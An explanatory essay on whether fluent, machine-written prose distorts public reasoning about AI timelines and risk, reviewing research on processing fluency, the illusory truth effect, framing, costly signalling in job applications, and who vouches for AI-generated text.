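# Does fluent machine-written prose distort public reasoning about AI?

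## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then write and answer in ordinary language. They produce fluent, confident prose at almost no cost, and people use them to write about many subjects, including AI. The worry is that readers may assume that a well-written paragraph is well supported, and so come to hold beliefs about AI more firmly than the paragraph's evidence justifies, especially beliefs about how soon powerful systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

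Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, call the general version of this worry the Fluency Trap: polish now costs next to nothing, so it no longer vouches for what a text claims, yet readers go on trusting it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of checking, and argues that the harm does not depend on how often the models are wrong. That seems right, and it is easy to miss. A smooth paragraph made up entirely of true statements can still leave a reader too sure. Neither work is about beliefs on AI in particular, though, and the narrower claim about those beliefs holds only if four things are true:

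1. Text from language models is easier to read, or sounds surer, than what people write for themselves.
2. Readers believe a text more because it has that quality.
3. Such text makes up a good part of the public debate on AI.
4. The resulting change in belief is larger than the evidence in the text warrants.

The claim fails if any one of these links does not hold. Machine prose might be fluent and convincing but have little effect because few people form their views of AI from it. Or it might be everywhere and change many minds by giving people good evidence they lacked, which would not distort their reasoning.

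### Basic terms

Processing fluency is how easy a person finds it to take something in. Most readers will get through "Chip prices halved in two years" faster than "Over a period of two years there occurred a reduction of one half in the price level of chips", although both report the same fact. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021), a review of the psychology, lists many sources of ease, including the contrast of print against paper, the coherence of a message, how often its words occur together in the language, and what the reader already knows. Some of these have to do with the substance. An incoherent argument is hard to follow, so the difficulty tells the reader something about the argument, whereas difficulty caused by a bad typeface does not.

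Sounding sure is different from being easy to read. A sentence can be easy but tentative ("Nobody knows, but it may be soon"), and many legal opinions are dense but certain. How sure a text sounds depends mostly on its hedges, which are words or phrases that mark uncertainty, such as "may" or "in our small sample". Language models are suspected of writing prose that is both easy and unhedged, but evidence that ease makes readers more likely to believe a claim does not show that a lack of hedges does too.

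Machine-written text is text that a language model generated in whole or large part. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, discloses that three language models did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

In machine-polished text, a person supplies the content and a model rewrites the wording. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) includes a diary entry about a house purchase and a week of watching films, next to a version that a model had polished as lightly as possible. The model capitalised "wednesday", added some commas and joined two clauses with "and". Saha and Feizi also asked models for heavier edits, up to "major" changes or altering three quarters of the words, so the border between polishing and writing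 is a matter of degree. Polishing is the more useful case for studying wording because the content is supposed to stay the same, though it may not. They kept only rewrites that scored at least 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but a rewrite could score that high and still lose an "about" or a "may".

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as "AGI will probably arrive before 2040." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ, and the estimated dates differ with them. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most paid work, across many fields, at least as well as people do. Someone who takes AGI to mean a machine that outperforms people at every task will name a later year, even if they agree about everything else.

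AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm, as in "Within ten years somebody will use AI to build a biological weapon". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, divides the most serious fears into two kinds, that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon and that people will lose control of it. The term covers much more than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered judgements from 272 experts, covers 24 kinds of risk and gives more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, as examples of catastrophic harm.

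A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to advanced AI leading to human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (reported in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Other people's figures may not be comparable with his because, as Scribner notes, some people count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control as doom, while others count only extinction. Survey designers try to fix the meaning in the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts its wording from an earlier survey, in which AI researchers were asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents must still decide for themselves what counts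 as severe.

### Persuasion and distortion

A text persuades when it changes someone's mind, and there is often nothing wrong with that. A reader who learns that a model has passed a test she thought was years away should shorten her timeline for AI progress. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls this rational persuasion, meaning influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and contrasts it with manipulation, which damages a person's ability to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Part of the difficulty is that the usual definitions depend on aims and on what the target understands, neither of which is visible in the text.

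Distortion is a narrower idea and needs no view of anyone's aims. It is a change in belief that wording alone causes, with the evidence and arguments held constant. Take two paragraphs about a survey (both the paragraphs and the survey are inventions):

> Six hundred AI researchers, 18% of those invited, answered a survey. Their median guess for AGI was 2041, which I think is the number to look at, though half the answers fell across a wide range, from 2033 to 2060. Two years earlier, the same question had a median answer of 2052. Expectations may have moved up by about eleven years, but I wouldn't rely on that too heavily.

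Six hundred AI researchers, 18% of those invited, estimated when AGI will arrive. Their median answer was 2041, and half of all answers fell between 2033 and 2060. Two years earlier, the median answer to the same question was 2052.

Both versions report the same survey figures, including the poor response rate. Suppose that people who read the halting version then expect AGI in 2044 on average, and people who read the smooth one expect it in 2038. The survey's findings cannot explain the six-year difference, because both groups read all of them.

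This definition excludes texts that mislead through their evidence, such as one that cites an invented survey or one that mentions the 2041 figure but omits the 18%. Language models can produce those too. Scholars of framing draw a similar distinction. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, an encyclopedia entry, uses "equivalence frames" only for logically equivalent ways of presenting one aspect of an issue, such as saying that two thirds of voters support a policy or that one third oppose it. Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of the issue, so their readers may have different information.

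There is a serious objection to the definition, and the pair above invites it. "I wouldn't lean on it too hard" is a judgement by someone who has presumably looked at the survey. Is that not evidence as well? The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, raised the point about framing experiments in general. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still tell a listener different things, because speakers do not pick their words at random. What a fair comparison needs is "information equivalence": the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between the two descriptions. In a later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, they give the argument in a line of probability. Let C be some fact that matters to the listener, and let the speaker choose between the wordings A and B. If

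P(speaker says A | C) > P(speaker says A | not C),

then it follows that

P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B).

Let C be "the writer has strong grounds". Suppose 100 writers on AI timelines have strong grounds and 100 do not, and that 80 of the first group and 30 of the second write without hedges. Of the 110 unhedged texts, 80 (about 73%) rest on strong grounds, compared with 20 of the 90 hedged texts (about 22%). A reader who knew this and gave more credit to the unhedged texts would be reasoning soundly. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take this view of framing in general, describing its effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information.

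So "the same evidence" has to include whatever the wording reveals about the writer. If one person wrote both paragraphs from the same notes, or a coin toss decided which style a program used, and the readers knew it, then the missing hedges would reveal nothing and all six years would be distortion. If the readers believed that two different experts had written them, some of the six years might be fair inference. Experimenters cannot assume that readers make no such inferences. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes the same difficulty in political surveys, where researchers vary a candidate's race and respondents infer the candidate's party from it. Readers of a halting text may likewise conclude that its author is careful, or human.

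### Distortion without a known answer

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so it may seem impossible to say whether a belief about it has gone wrong. Estimates of p(doom) are even harder to check. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is a poor test when the outcome is everyone's death, because nobody would be left to check the result. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom), so a figure can't be checked against an agreed calculation either.

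We can detect distortion without knowing the true answer, because it is a difference between two groups of readers. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates this with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bull's-eye isn't visible. You can't tell which team shot closest to the centre, but you can see which team's shots are scattered. Similarly, if two groups had the same evidence and their estimates ended up six years apart, at least one of them gave it the wrong weight, whatever the true date turns out to be.

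The gap could mean that the smooth paragraph made its readers too confident, or that the halting one made its readers doubt a good survey. To say that machine prose pushes belief *beyond* the evidence, a researcher also needs a neutral standard, such as what people conclude from the bare figures in a table. The last of the four links is therefore harder to establish than the definition of distortion suggests.

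Distortion, as defined here, can reduce alarm about AI as well as increase it. A model can write "AI will slip out of our control within a decade", "Fears about AI are science fiction" and "AI will cure most diseases by 2035" with equal fluency. If confident, fluent wording strengthens whatever a text claims, the direction of the public's error depends on which texts people read. Opposite distortions could cancel out in a national average while moving individual readers' views further apart, and a poll that reported only the average would not reveal this.

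### How researchers measure a change in belief

Researchers usually run a randomised experiment, in which they recruit hundreds or thousands of people and randomly assign what each person reads. Random assignment makes groups of that size similar in prior opinions, education and temperament, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the reading caused the difference. The people who do not get the text under study form the control group. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes passive control groups, which receive nothing, from active ones, which receive a different message. In another design, researchers question the same people before and after they read.

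Participants then commonly rate their agreement with a statement such as "AI will match human abilities within ten years" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The persuasion effect is the average rating among those who read the message minus the average in the control group. If people who read nothing average 40, readers of the halting paragraph 46 and readers of the smooth one 51, the smooth paragraph has a persuasion effect of 11 points. The halting paragraph has an effect of 6 points, so the other 5 are due to the wording. Those 5 points count as distortion if readers had no good reason to infer anything from the wording. A study with only the smooth text and a passive control group would find the 11-point effect but couldn't show how much of it was due to the wording.

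Figures like these measure agreement, not probability, so a rise from 40 to 51 does not mean that anyone now thinks AGI is 11 percentage points more likely. An average change of 5 points could come from every reader moving a little or from one in ten moving by 50 and the rest not moving.

Different kinds of research address different parts of the claim. Theory and laboratory psychology examine whether ease raises belief, and why it would. Studies that present the same opinion in human and machine wording test this with real machine prose, and also show whether that prose is easier to read or sounds more certain. Persuasion experiments measure how far messages written by language models move people, but often don't separate the effect of evidence from that of wording. Research on people's beliefs about AI gives an idea of how easily those beliefs shift at all, which any estimate of excess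 needs. Tests of models' output about AI and its makers indicate which way their text might push readers. Counts of published writing estimate how common such text is in the debate. Studies of writers and institutions examine influence that starts before a text reaches its audience, and trials of labels and warnings test whether readers can correct for what they are reading. No known study tests all four links together.

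## Why ease of reading can signal truth, and when it stops doing so

The psychologists Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argued in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that it is often reasonable to trust a claim because it is easy to read, even though the neatness of a sentence has no bearing on the facts it reports. They used the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that gives right answers more often than chance would, whether or not the person knows why the process works. For example, when researchers asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people, Germans, many of whom had heard only of San Diego, did better than Americans, who knew both cities. Large cities appear more often in foreign news, so recognising a city's name is a decent guide to its size, even for someone who has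 never thought about why.

Reber and Unkelbach's main case is repetition, because a statement that people have met before is easier to take in (and laboratory experiments find that they also rate it as truer). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)].

They count only statements that the person has met before, and assume that meeting a statement makes true and false ones equally fluent. The fluency terms in Bayes' theorem then cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). So a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false as long as more than half of the statements the person has met are true.

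There are good reasons to think this condition usually holds. People mostly say what they believe. The Pyramid of Cheops also has only one correct height and many possible wrong ones, so no single wrong figure is likely to come up as often as the right one unless a particular error catches on. Suppose that 90 out of 100 familiar statements are true and that a reader accepts 60% of them, about the rate Reber and Unkelbach report from an earlier experiment. The reader will accept 54 of the true statements and reject four of the false ones. That makes 58 correct judgements, more than the 50 expected from guessing at random but fewer than the 90 from accepting every statement.

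The argument proves less than it seems to, because once the fluency terms cancel, the ten false statements are as easy as the rest, and ease cannot help a reader find them. The 58 correct judgements come from the high share of true statements, and a reader who accepted 60% of all the statements at random would do just as well. Reber and Unkelbach print a reviewer's calculation in which ease does help. The reviewer counts every possible statement, including those nobody has ever made, and assumes that one in a thousand is true. If a third of the true statements are fluent but only one in a thousand of the false ones is, fluency raises a statement's chance of being true from 0.1% to 25%, so a fluent statement is still probably false. Similarly, prose style can help a reader judge an argument only if sound arguments are well written more often than unsound ones.

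Reber and Unkelbach name advertising and political campaigns as settings where their condition may fail, because people there repeat false claims on purpose. Readers who know that a source is unreliable may later remember the claim but forget where it came from. The case is also weaker for opinions, such as whether monarchy is a good form of government, because no outside fact settles them, although people presumably apply the same habit to them. Similarly, no outside fact can yet settle a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035.

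People can learn from experience to trust ease only if true information feels easier than false information. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to test this, in five experiments with 712 participants. Participants found true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct calculations easier to read or listen to than incorrect ones. In one experiment, the effect held independently of how familiar the statements were. In a large replication of the first experiment, however, the difference disappeared for statements whose truth the participants did not know.

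People seem to find information easier to read when they already believe it, whether or not it is true. That makes ease a poor guide to truth on unsettled questions. A reader convinced that AI will escape human control may find a paragraph that agrees with her easier to read than one that doesn't, and then take that ease as a further reason for her belief.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader comes across an argument about AI timelines and cannot judge its substance. (All the numbers here are made up.) Before considering how well it is written, she gives it a 50% chance of being sound, which is her prior. Suppose also that people write 70% of sound arguments well but only 40% of unsound ones, because muddled thinking tends to produce muddled prose. Out of 200 arguments, half of them sound, 70 sound ones and 40 unsound ones are well written. A well-written argument therefore has a 70 in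 110 chance of being sound, or about 64%, so she is right to believe it more. A badly written one has a 30 in 90 chance, or about 33%.

Suppose language models now do the writing, so that 95% of both sound and unsound arguments are well written. Good prose then comes with 95 sound arguments and 95 unsound ones, so her belief should stay at 50%. If she keeps her old habit, she will still raise it to 64%, which is 14 points too high. That increase was a fair inference when people did the writing, but the same reasoning now distorts her belief.

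She also errs the other way on the few clumsy texts that remain, giving them a 33% chance of being sound when she should give them 50%. In the old world, her high and low estimates averaged out to the correct 50%. With 95% of arguments well written, her average rises to about 62%, though still only half of the arguments are sound.

Less extreme assumptions give smaller errors. If models write only half of the arguments, good prose should raise her belief to 55%, so her old habit puts it 9 points too high. But if people with weak arguments rely on models more, so that 95% of unsound arguments and only 80% of sound ones are well written, good prose is weak evidence that an argument is unsound, and her belief should fall to 46%.

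A language model can also turn one source into many texts. Suppose the reader finds five well-written articles saying that AGI is near and takes them to be independent, when all five are rewrites of a single blog post. Under her old habit, she multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by 70/40, or 1.75, for each article. If she starts at even odds, five articles bring her to 1.75⁵, or about 16.4 to 1, which is a belief of about 94%. That would be right if five people had reached the conclusion separately and written it up without help. With five rewrites, she should be only 64% confident if the original was a well-written post by a person, and 50% if a model wrote that too.

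If she gave up the old habit of giving credit for style, she would stay at 50% however many copies she read. But real copies also repeat the post's arguments, and she might count those five times even if she ignored the prose.

### Costly signals and cheap prose

Economists would call good prose, before AI could write it, a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates. Suppose two writers would each work up to ten hours to be believed. One understands AI forecasting and can write a clear article about it in six hours, while the other doesn't and would need fourteen. Only the first will write the article, so readers can trust clear articles. If both writers have a model that produces the article in a minute, both will publish. As *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) explains, AI weakens the signal by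 shrinking the difference in effort.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes how academic reviewers took clear prose for clear thought and thorough description for thorough method, which did no harm while writing well was difficult. He proposes that they should now mostly disregard the writing. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how such a habit becomes harmful. In the model, polish somewhat sways reviewers, and once the effort it takes falls below a certain threshold, a journal that used to do good does harm, although its reviewers behave exactly as before. If polishing takes no effort at all, it no longer draws authors away from the substance of their work, and the only remaining loss is waste.

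Job applications provide much better data. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from 2021 to mid-2024 on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score every proposal from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a large sample of the later ones, giving most weight to signs that the applicant had read and understood the job post. They used click records to estimate how long each applicant had spent on the application.

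Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for fit to the job (a fairly typical difference between two proposals) helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Applicants who spent longer wrote better-fitted proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore learn something useful from the proposals, even though the average one took only about a minute and a half to write.

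By 2024 the same difference in score was worth about $15, and the scores no longer predicted whether a job would go well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took the applicant less time tended to score higher, so a well-fitted proposal was, if anything, a sign of haste, much like the good prose in the 46% case above.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by fitting an economic model to the earlier data and simulating a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but nobody has observed this outcome in practice. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also studied Freelancer.com, likewise found that cover letters had become less informative. It found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates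 or wages, though who gets the jobs could still have changed.

This evidence supports the theory of costly signals more than the worry about fluent prose. Employers valued tailoring. Galdin and Silbert also scored general qualities, including clear English and a professional tone, and these had no detectable value to employers even before ChatGPT. The employers may never have trusted polish, so their behaviour is weak evidence about readers who do.

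### How fast readers can relearn the cue

Unlike the reader in the worked example, employers on Freelancer.com noticed that the world had changed. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher, on a scale that ran to 18, had a 30% to 40% better chance of success. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT came out, and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its writing tool in April 2023. The average employer in the sample posted fewer than two jobs in either period, so few can have learned from their own bad hires. More likely, they noticed that dozens of applicants were suddenly writing very attentive proposals, or they had tried ChatGPT themselves.

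People may also be able to relearn what ease of reading signals. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people trust ease because experience has taught them that it goes with truth, and found that training could teach them the opposite. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* fits this view, since the same ease would be unlikely to make a claim seem both truer and more fake if people always interpreted it the same way. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, found that people rely on ease less after feedback that it has misled them.

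These lessons were unusually concentrated, however. Participants in the first experiment by Scholl and colleagues judged 56 statements in a row, with feedback after each, and the researchers expected the effect mainly in the later trials. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, used 60 training statements and found that people's trust in repeated statements was harder to reverse than their trust in clearly printed ones, and that what people learned about print did not carry over to repetition. If prose style works like print, a reader could learn to distrust smooth writing and still believe a claim because she has seen it repeatedly.

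The worked example gives a rough idea of how long relearning might take outside the laboratory. Suppose the reader thinks she is equally likely to live in the old world, where 64% of well-written arguments are sound, or the new one, where 50% are. If she is in the new world and reasons perfectly, she will typically need to learn whether nearly 80 well-written arguments were sound before she can be 95% sure of it. At one a month, that takes more than six years. She could learn something fairly soon from claims about what a model will be able to do by next summer, but she may learn nothing from forecasts of when AGI will arrive until it does.

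People can skip this slow process if they know that something feels easy for an irrelevant reason. Scholl and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people with this knowledge discounted ease when judging how common something was, and sometimes overcorrected. Knowing that a model had polished a text might likewise lead readers to discount its fluency, and those who overcorrected would judge good arguments too harshly because they were well written.

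It is unclear how far ordinary readers have already adjusted. Zhang and colleagues showed 81 people fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. With no other signal to judge by, participants rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart. But all the summaries were fluent, so the comparison cannot show whether fluency made participants trust any of them more.

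### Who vouches for the text

Even if writing takes no effort, being wrong in public still has consequences for the writer, and readers could rely on that instead. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a related point in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* ("LLM" stands for large language model), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk that now restricts machine-written posts. When people assert something, they stake some of their reputation on it, and others can track how often they are right and on which subjects. Readers can also ask them what they meant, which alternatives they rejected and where they are least sure. If someone merely posts a model's output, there is no thinking behind the words for readers to question. Benson-Tilsen does not consider such text testimony, even if every sentence in it is true.

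Being able to question people also protects against counting one source several times. In one of the essay's examples, David decides that Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can find that out by asking them. The reader of five rewritten articles on AGI may have nobody to ask. Benson-Tilsen worries that unsourced claims pass for consensus in this way, and thinks text from language models is full of them.

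How much this matters depends on what readers have to take on trust. Nobody needs to vouch for a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. But most of the evidence in "I expect AGI by 2032" is the judgement of the person who expects it, so the sentence gives readers very little evidence if no one actually does.

One objection is that people can vouch for words they did not write, as ministers do when they deliver a speechwriter's text and answer for it afterwards. An author who reads every sentence of a model's draft, believes it and signs it has staked her reputation and can take questions. The RAND researchers who checked and revised a machine-drafted report on AGI forecasting did something similar. Benson-Tilsen concedes part of this, writing that the case against machine-written text weakens the more an author changes it, and that honest scrutiny would in practice change it a lot.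 But the number of changes can hardly matter, since an author who checks every claim and finds nothing to correct has vouched for the text as fully as one who rewrites half of it.

Approving a sentence takes much less work than writing one. An author who writes "AGI will probably arrive before 2035" has had to choose the word "probably". If a model writes the sentence, she only has to find nothing wrong with it, and if ease of reading raises belief, the draft may persuade her before anyone else reads it. She can then endorse the claim sincerely with little basis for it. Readers can't tell from her name whether she spent a week checking the draft or ten minutes skimming it. Skimming would eventually damage her reputation, but with a forecast for 2035 that could take nine years.

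## Laboratory studies of ease and perceived truth

People judge statements to be truer if they have encountered them before or can process them easily. Psychologists call this the truth effect and have studied it since 1977, mostly by showing people trivia.

For the first of these experiments, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (*Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, 1977) wrote 60 plausible statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects that few college students would know to be true or false. One of the false statements, quoted in the later paper *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in every session and the rest were new. Although participants had received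 no evidence between sessions, they became more confident that the repeated statements, both true and false, were true. Their ratings of the new statements stayed the same.

Repeating a claim makes it easier to read, but a participant might also half remember it and assume that she learned it somewhere reliable. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore varied ease of reading without repeating anything. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students called the harder ones true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the easier ones more often. It is hard to see what a reader could fairly infer about Osorno's location from the colour of the sentence, so this is a case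 of belief changing without evidence. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

### How large the effect is

In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies of how repetition affects perceived truth. They compared the rise in a statement's truth rating between the first and second time a person sees it with the gap in ratings between repeated and new statements in the same session. The gap was larger than the rise, averaging about half a standard deviation, so new statements seem to lose some credibility when they appear next to familiar ones.

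The most recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), is much bigger, covering 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The plain average effect was 0.57 standard deviations, but small studies had found larger effects than big ones. That is a common sign of publication bias, because small studies with weak results are the most likely to stay unpublished. The first draft didn't correct for this, and a statistician complained in the published *Peer Review File* that the estimates were probably inflated. The final version fits a trend relating the studies' results to their precision and uses it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The corrected estimate is 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

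So about a third of the apparent effect goes away, and the rest is small but hard to doubt. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means that about 64% of participants' scores for repeated statements are higher than the average score for new ones, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The equivalent figure for Reber and Schwarz's colours is 55%.

The effect also varies a great deal between experiments. In the uncorrected analysis, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5 around the mean of 0.57, so roughly one in eight would be below zero. Much depends on what people do when they first read a statement. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues found no truth effect when people attended to accuracy on first reading, though it did appear otherwise. Both results held when the claims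 were surrounded by a lot of advertising, which might have put participants on their guard.

The effect also varies with the information participants receive about a statement's truth. In Ye and colleagues' supplementary analysis, it was 0.43 when participants had no such information. It fell to 0.01 when the statement was first introduced by a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", and reversed to −0.90 when participants learned after reading that the statement was false. With a plain "false" label, the effect was 0.27, but this estimate comes from only five results and is hard to distinguish from either zero or the full effect.

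The phrases resemble the hedges that language models are suspected of leaving out. Sure-sounding phrases did not strengthen the effect of repetition. Statements that began with something like "it is certain that" showed an effect of 0.16, based on seven results, with a wide margin of error. Perhaps any comment on how likely a claim is prompts people to evaluate it. These figures describe how a phrase changes the effect of repetition, not how much a hedge lowers belief the first time someone reads a claim.

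Researchers also can't say which readers are most at risk. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) measured the effect in 166 people twice, about a week apart, and found that a person's first score hardly predicted the second. They attribute this to the standard measures, which are too noisy to assess individuals. They also describe a reanalysis of eight earlier data sets in which most people believed repeated statements more, but some consistently believed them less.

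### Why repetition makes a statement seem true

According to the older explanation, reading a statement once makes it easier to read again. The reader notices the ease but not its source, and she takes it as a sign that the statement is true because true things have usually felt easy to her. The colour experiment is the main support for this explanation, because it made statements easier to read without an earlier reading.

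Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, propose that people judge whether a statement is true by what it calls up in memory. Calio and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", was a German fighter pilot in the First World War. Reading it activates what the reader has stored about the Red Baron and the war, along with the links between them, and creates new links where there were none. On a second reading, more in the reader's memory corresponds to the statement, and the pieces agree with one another, so it seems true. The statement is also easier to read by then, but on this account the ease is a by-product and isn't needed to explain why the statement seems true.

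The two explanations predict different results when a statement is familiar in most respects but conflicts with what the reader has seen. In one of Unkelbach and Rom's experiments, people who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera then responded faster to the statement that *Falstaff* was his last. If faster processing made statements more believable, they should have believed the second statement more, but they believed it less, even though it is correct.

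Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, reply that response times do not separate two kinds of ease. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out the words on the page, and conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping their meaning and fitting it to what one already knows. The *Falstaff* sentence may have been easy in the first way and hard in the second. This distinction preserves the fluency account, but if "ease" includes agreement with what is in memory, the two theories are nearly the same, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against only one of them.

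Both explanations may be partly right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used participants' answers and response times in a statistical model of how they reached a decision. They read repeated questions faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. When the model included reading time in the decision, they also built up support for "true" more quickly.

The two theories predict different effects when a language model turns a clumsy argument for short AI timelines into smooth prose without changing its content. If the feeling of ease makes claims seem true, readers should find the new version more convincing. If agreement with memory does, the rewrite should have little effect unless its phrases happen to call up more of what readers already know. Both theories predict that someone who has read the same claim in ten articles will believe it more, however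 badly the articles were written. There is also far more evidence for repetition than for any other source of ease, so these experiments give more reason to worry about how much text language models produce than about how polished it is.

### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Ease can come from legible handwriting or a familiar accent, as Schwarz and colleagues note, and researchers long assumed that every source affected judgment in the same way. Vogel and colleagues tested this by varying two sources at once, repetition and visual contrast. Participants first rated how interesting they found 28 trivia statements. They then saw 56 statements, half new and half paraphrases of the earlier ones, in high or low contrast against the background. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" was paraphrased as "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his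 journeys". Some participants judged whether the statements were true, and others judged whether they looked pretty.

Repeated content raised truth ratings from 4.09 to 4.52 on a six-point scale, while high contrast raised them only from 4.26 to 4.36. Prettiness ratings showed the reverse pattern, with contrast adding a full point and repetition having no detectable effect. This reversal counts against the explanation that repetition affected truth ratings more simply because it made statements easier to process than contrast did. In a second experiment, participants learned which judgment to make only after each statement had disappeared. Both effects on truth ratings were larger than in the first experiment, but the effect of repetition was again much larger than that of contrast.

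When the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, repetition raised perceived truth by about 9 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, and clear print raised it by about 2 and 5. The repetition results are especially relevant to machine-written text because the repeated statements were reworded. A model that rewrites one blog post five times produces this kind of repetition, and a reader who would notice a copied sentence may not notice a paraphrase.

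Prose style probably falls between the two kinds of ease. A well-built sentence makes the meaning easier to extract, which should count as conceptual fluency, but it does not change how legible the letters are. It also does not necessarily make the meaning fit what the reader already believes, and repetition may supply that fit. Vogel and colleagues expect many real sources of ease to be mixed in this way and leave them for later experiments.

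Clear print affects belief so weakly that a little feedback can create or remove the effect. In the first experiment by Scholl and colleagues, 88 students judged whether obscure statements, shown in high or low contrast, were true. During the first half, answers matched the rule "clear means true" 52% of the time in one group and 48% in the other, against 50% expected from guessing. After feedback that rewarded the rule, the first group's figure rose to 58%. The second group, whose feedback was unrelated to clarity, ended at 46%. In a later experiment, students who had learned the rule from colours also applied it to cramped, upside-down print.

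People who learn to distrust clear print may also come to distrust repeated statements, but this seems to depend on whether print and repetition vary together. Unkelbach trained people to distrust clear print, and they then distrusted repeated statements as well. Silva and colleagues varied print and repetition together and found no such transfer. Ordinary reading is closer to the second experiment, since a text about AI can be well written, familiar, both or neither.

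### Studies of wording

Few experiments have changed the wording of a claim and nothing else. In one from 2000, which Vogel and colleagues cite, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people rated aphorisms as more accurate when they rhymed. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" was rated more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the experimenters told participants to separate the poetry from the content.

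The best-known experiments are Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 studies of needlessly long words. He replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. However, the readers were judging the writer, and someone who uses needlessly long words may really be hiding something. Sher and McKenzie would call this kind of inference reasonable, so the result does not show that plainer words make a claim seem truer when readers have nothing to infer about its author.

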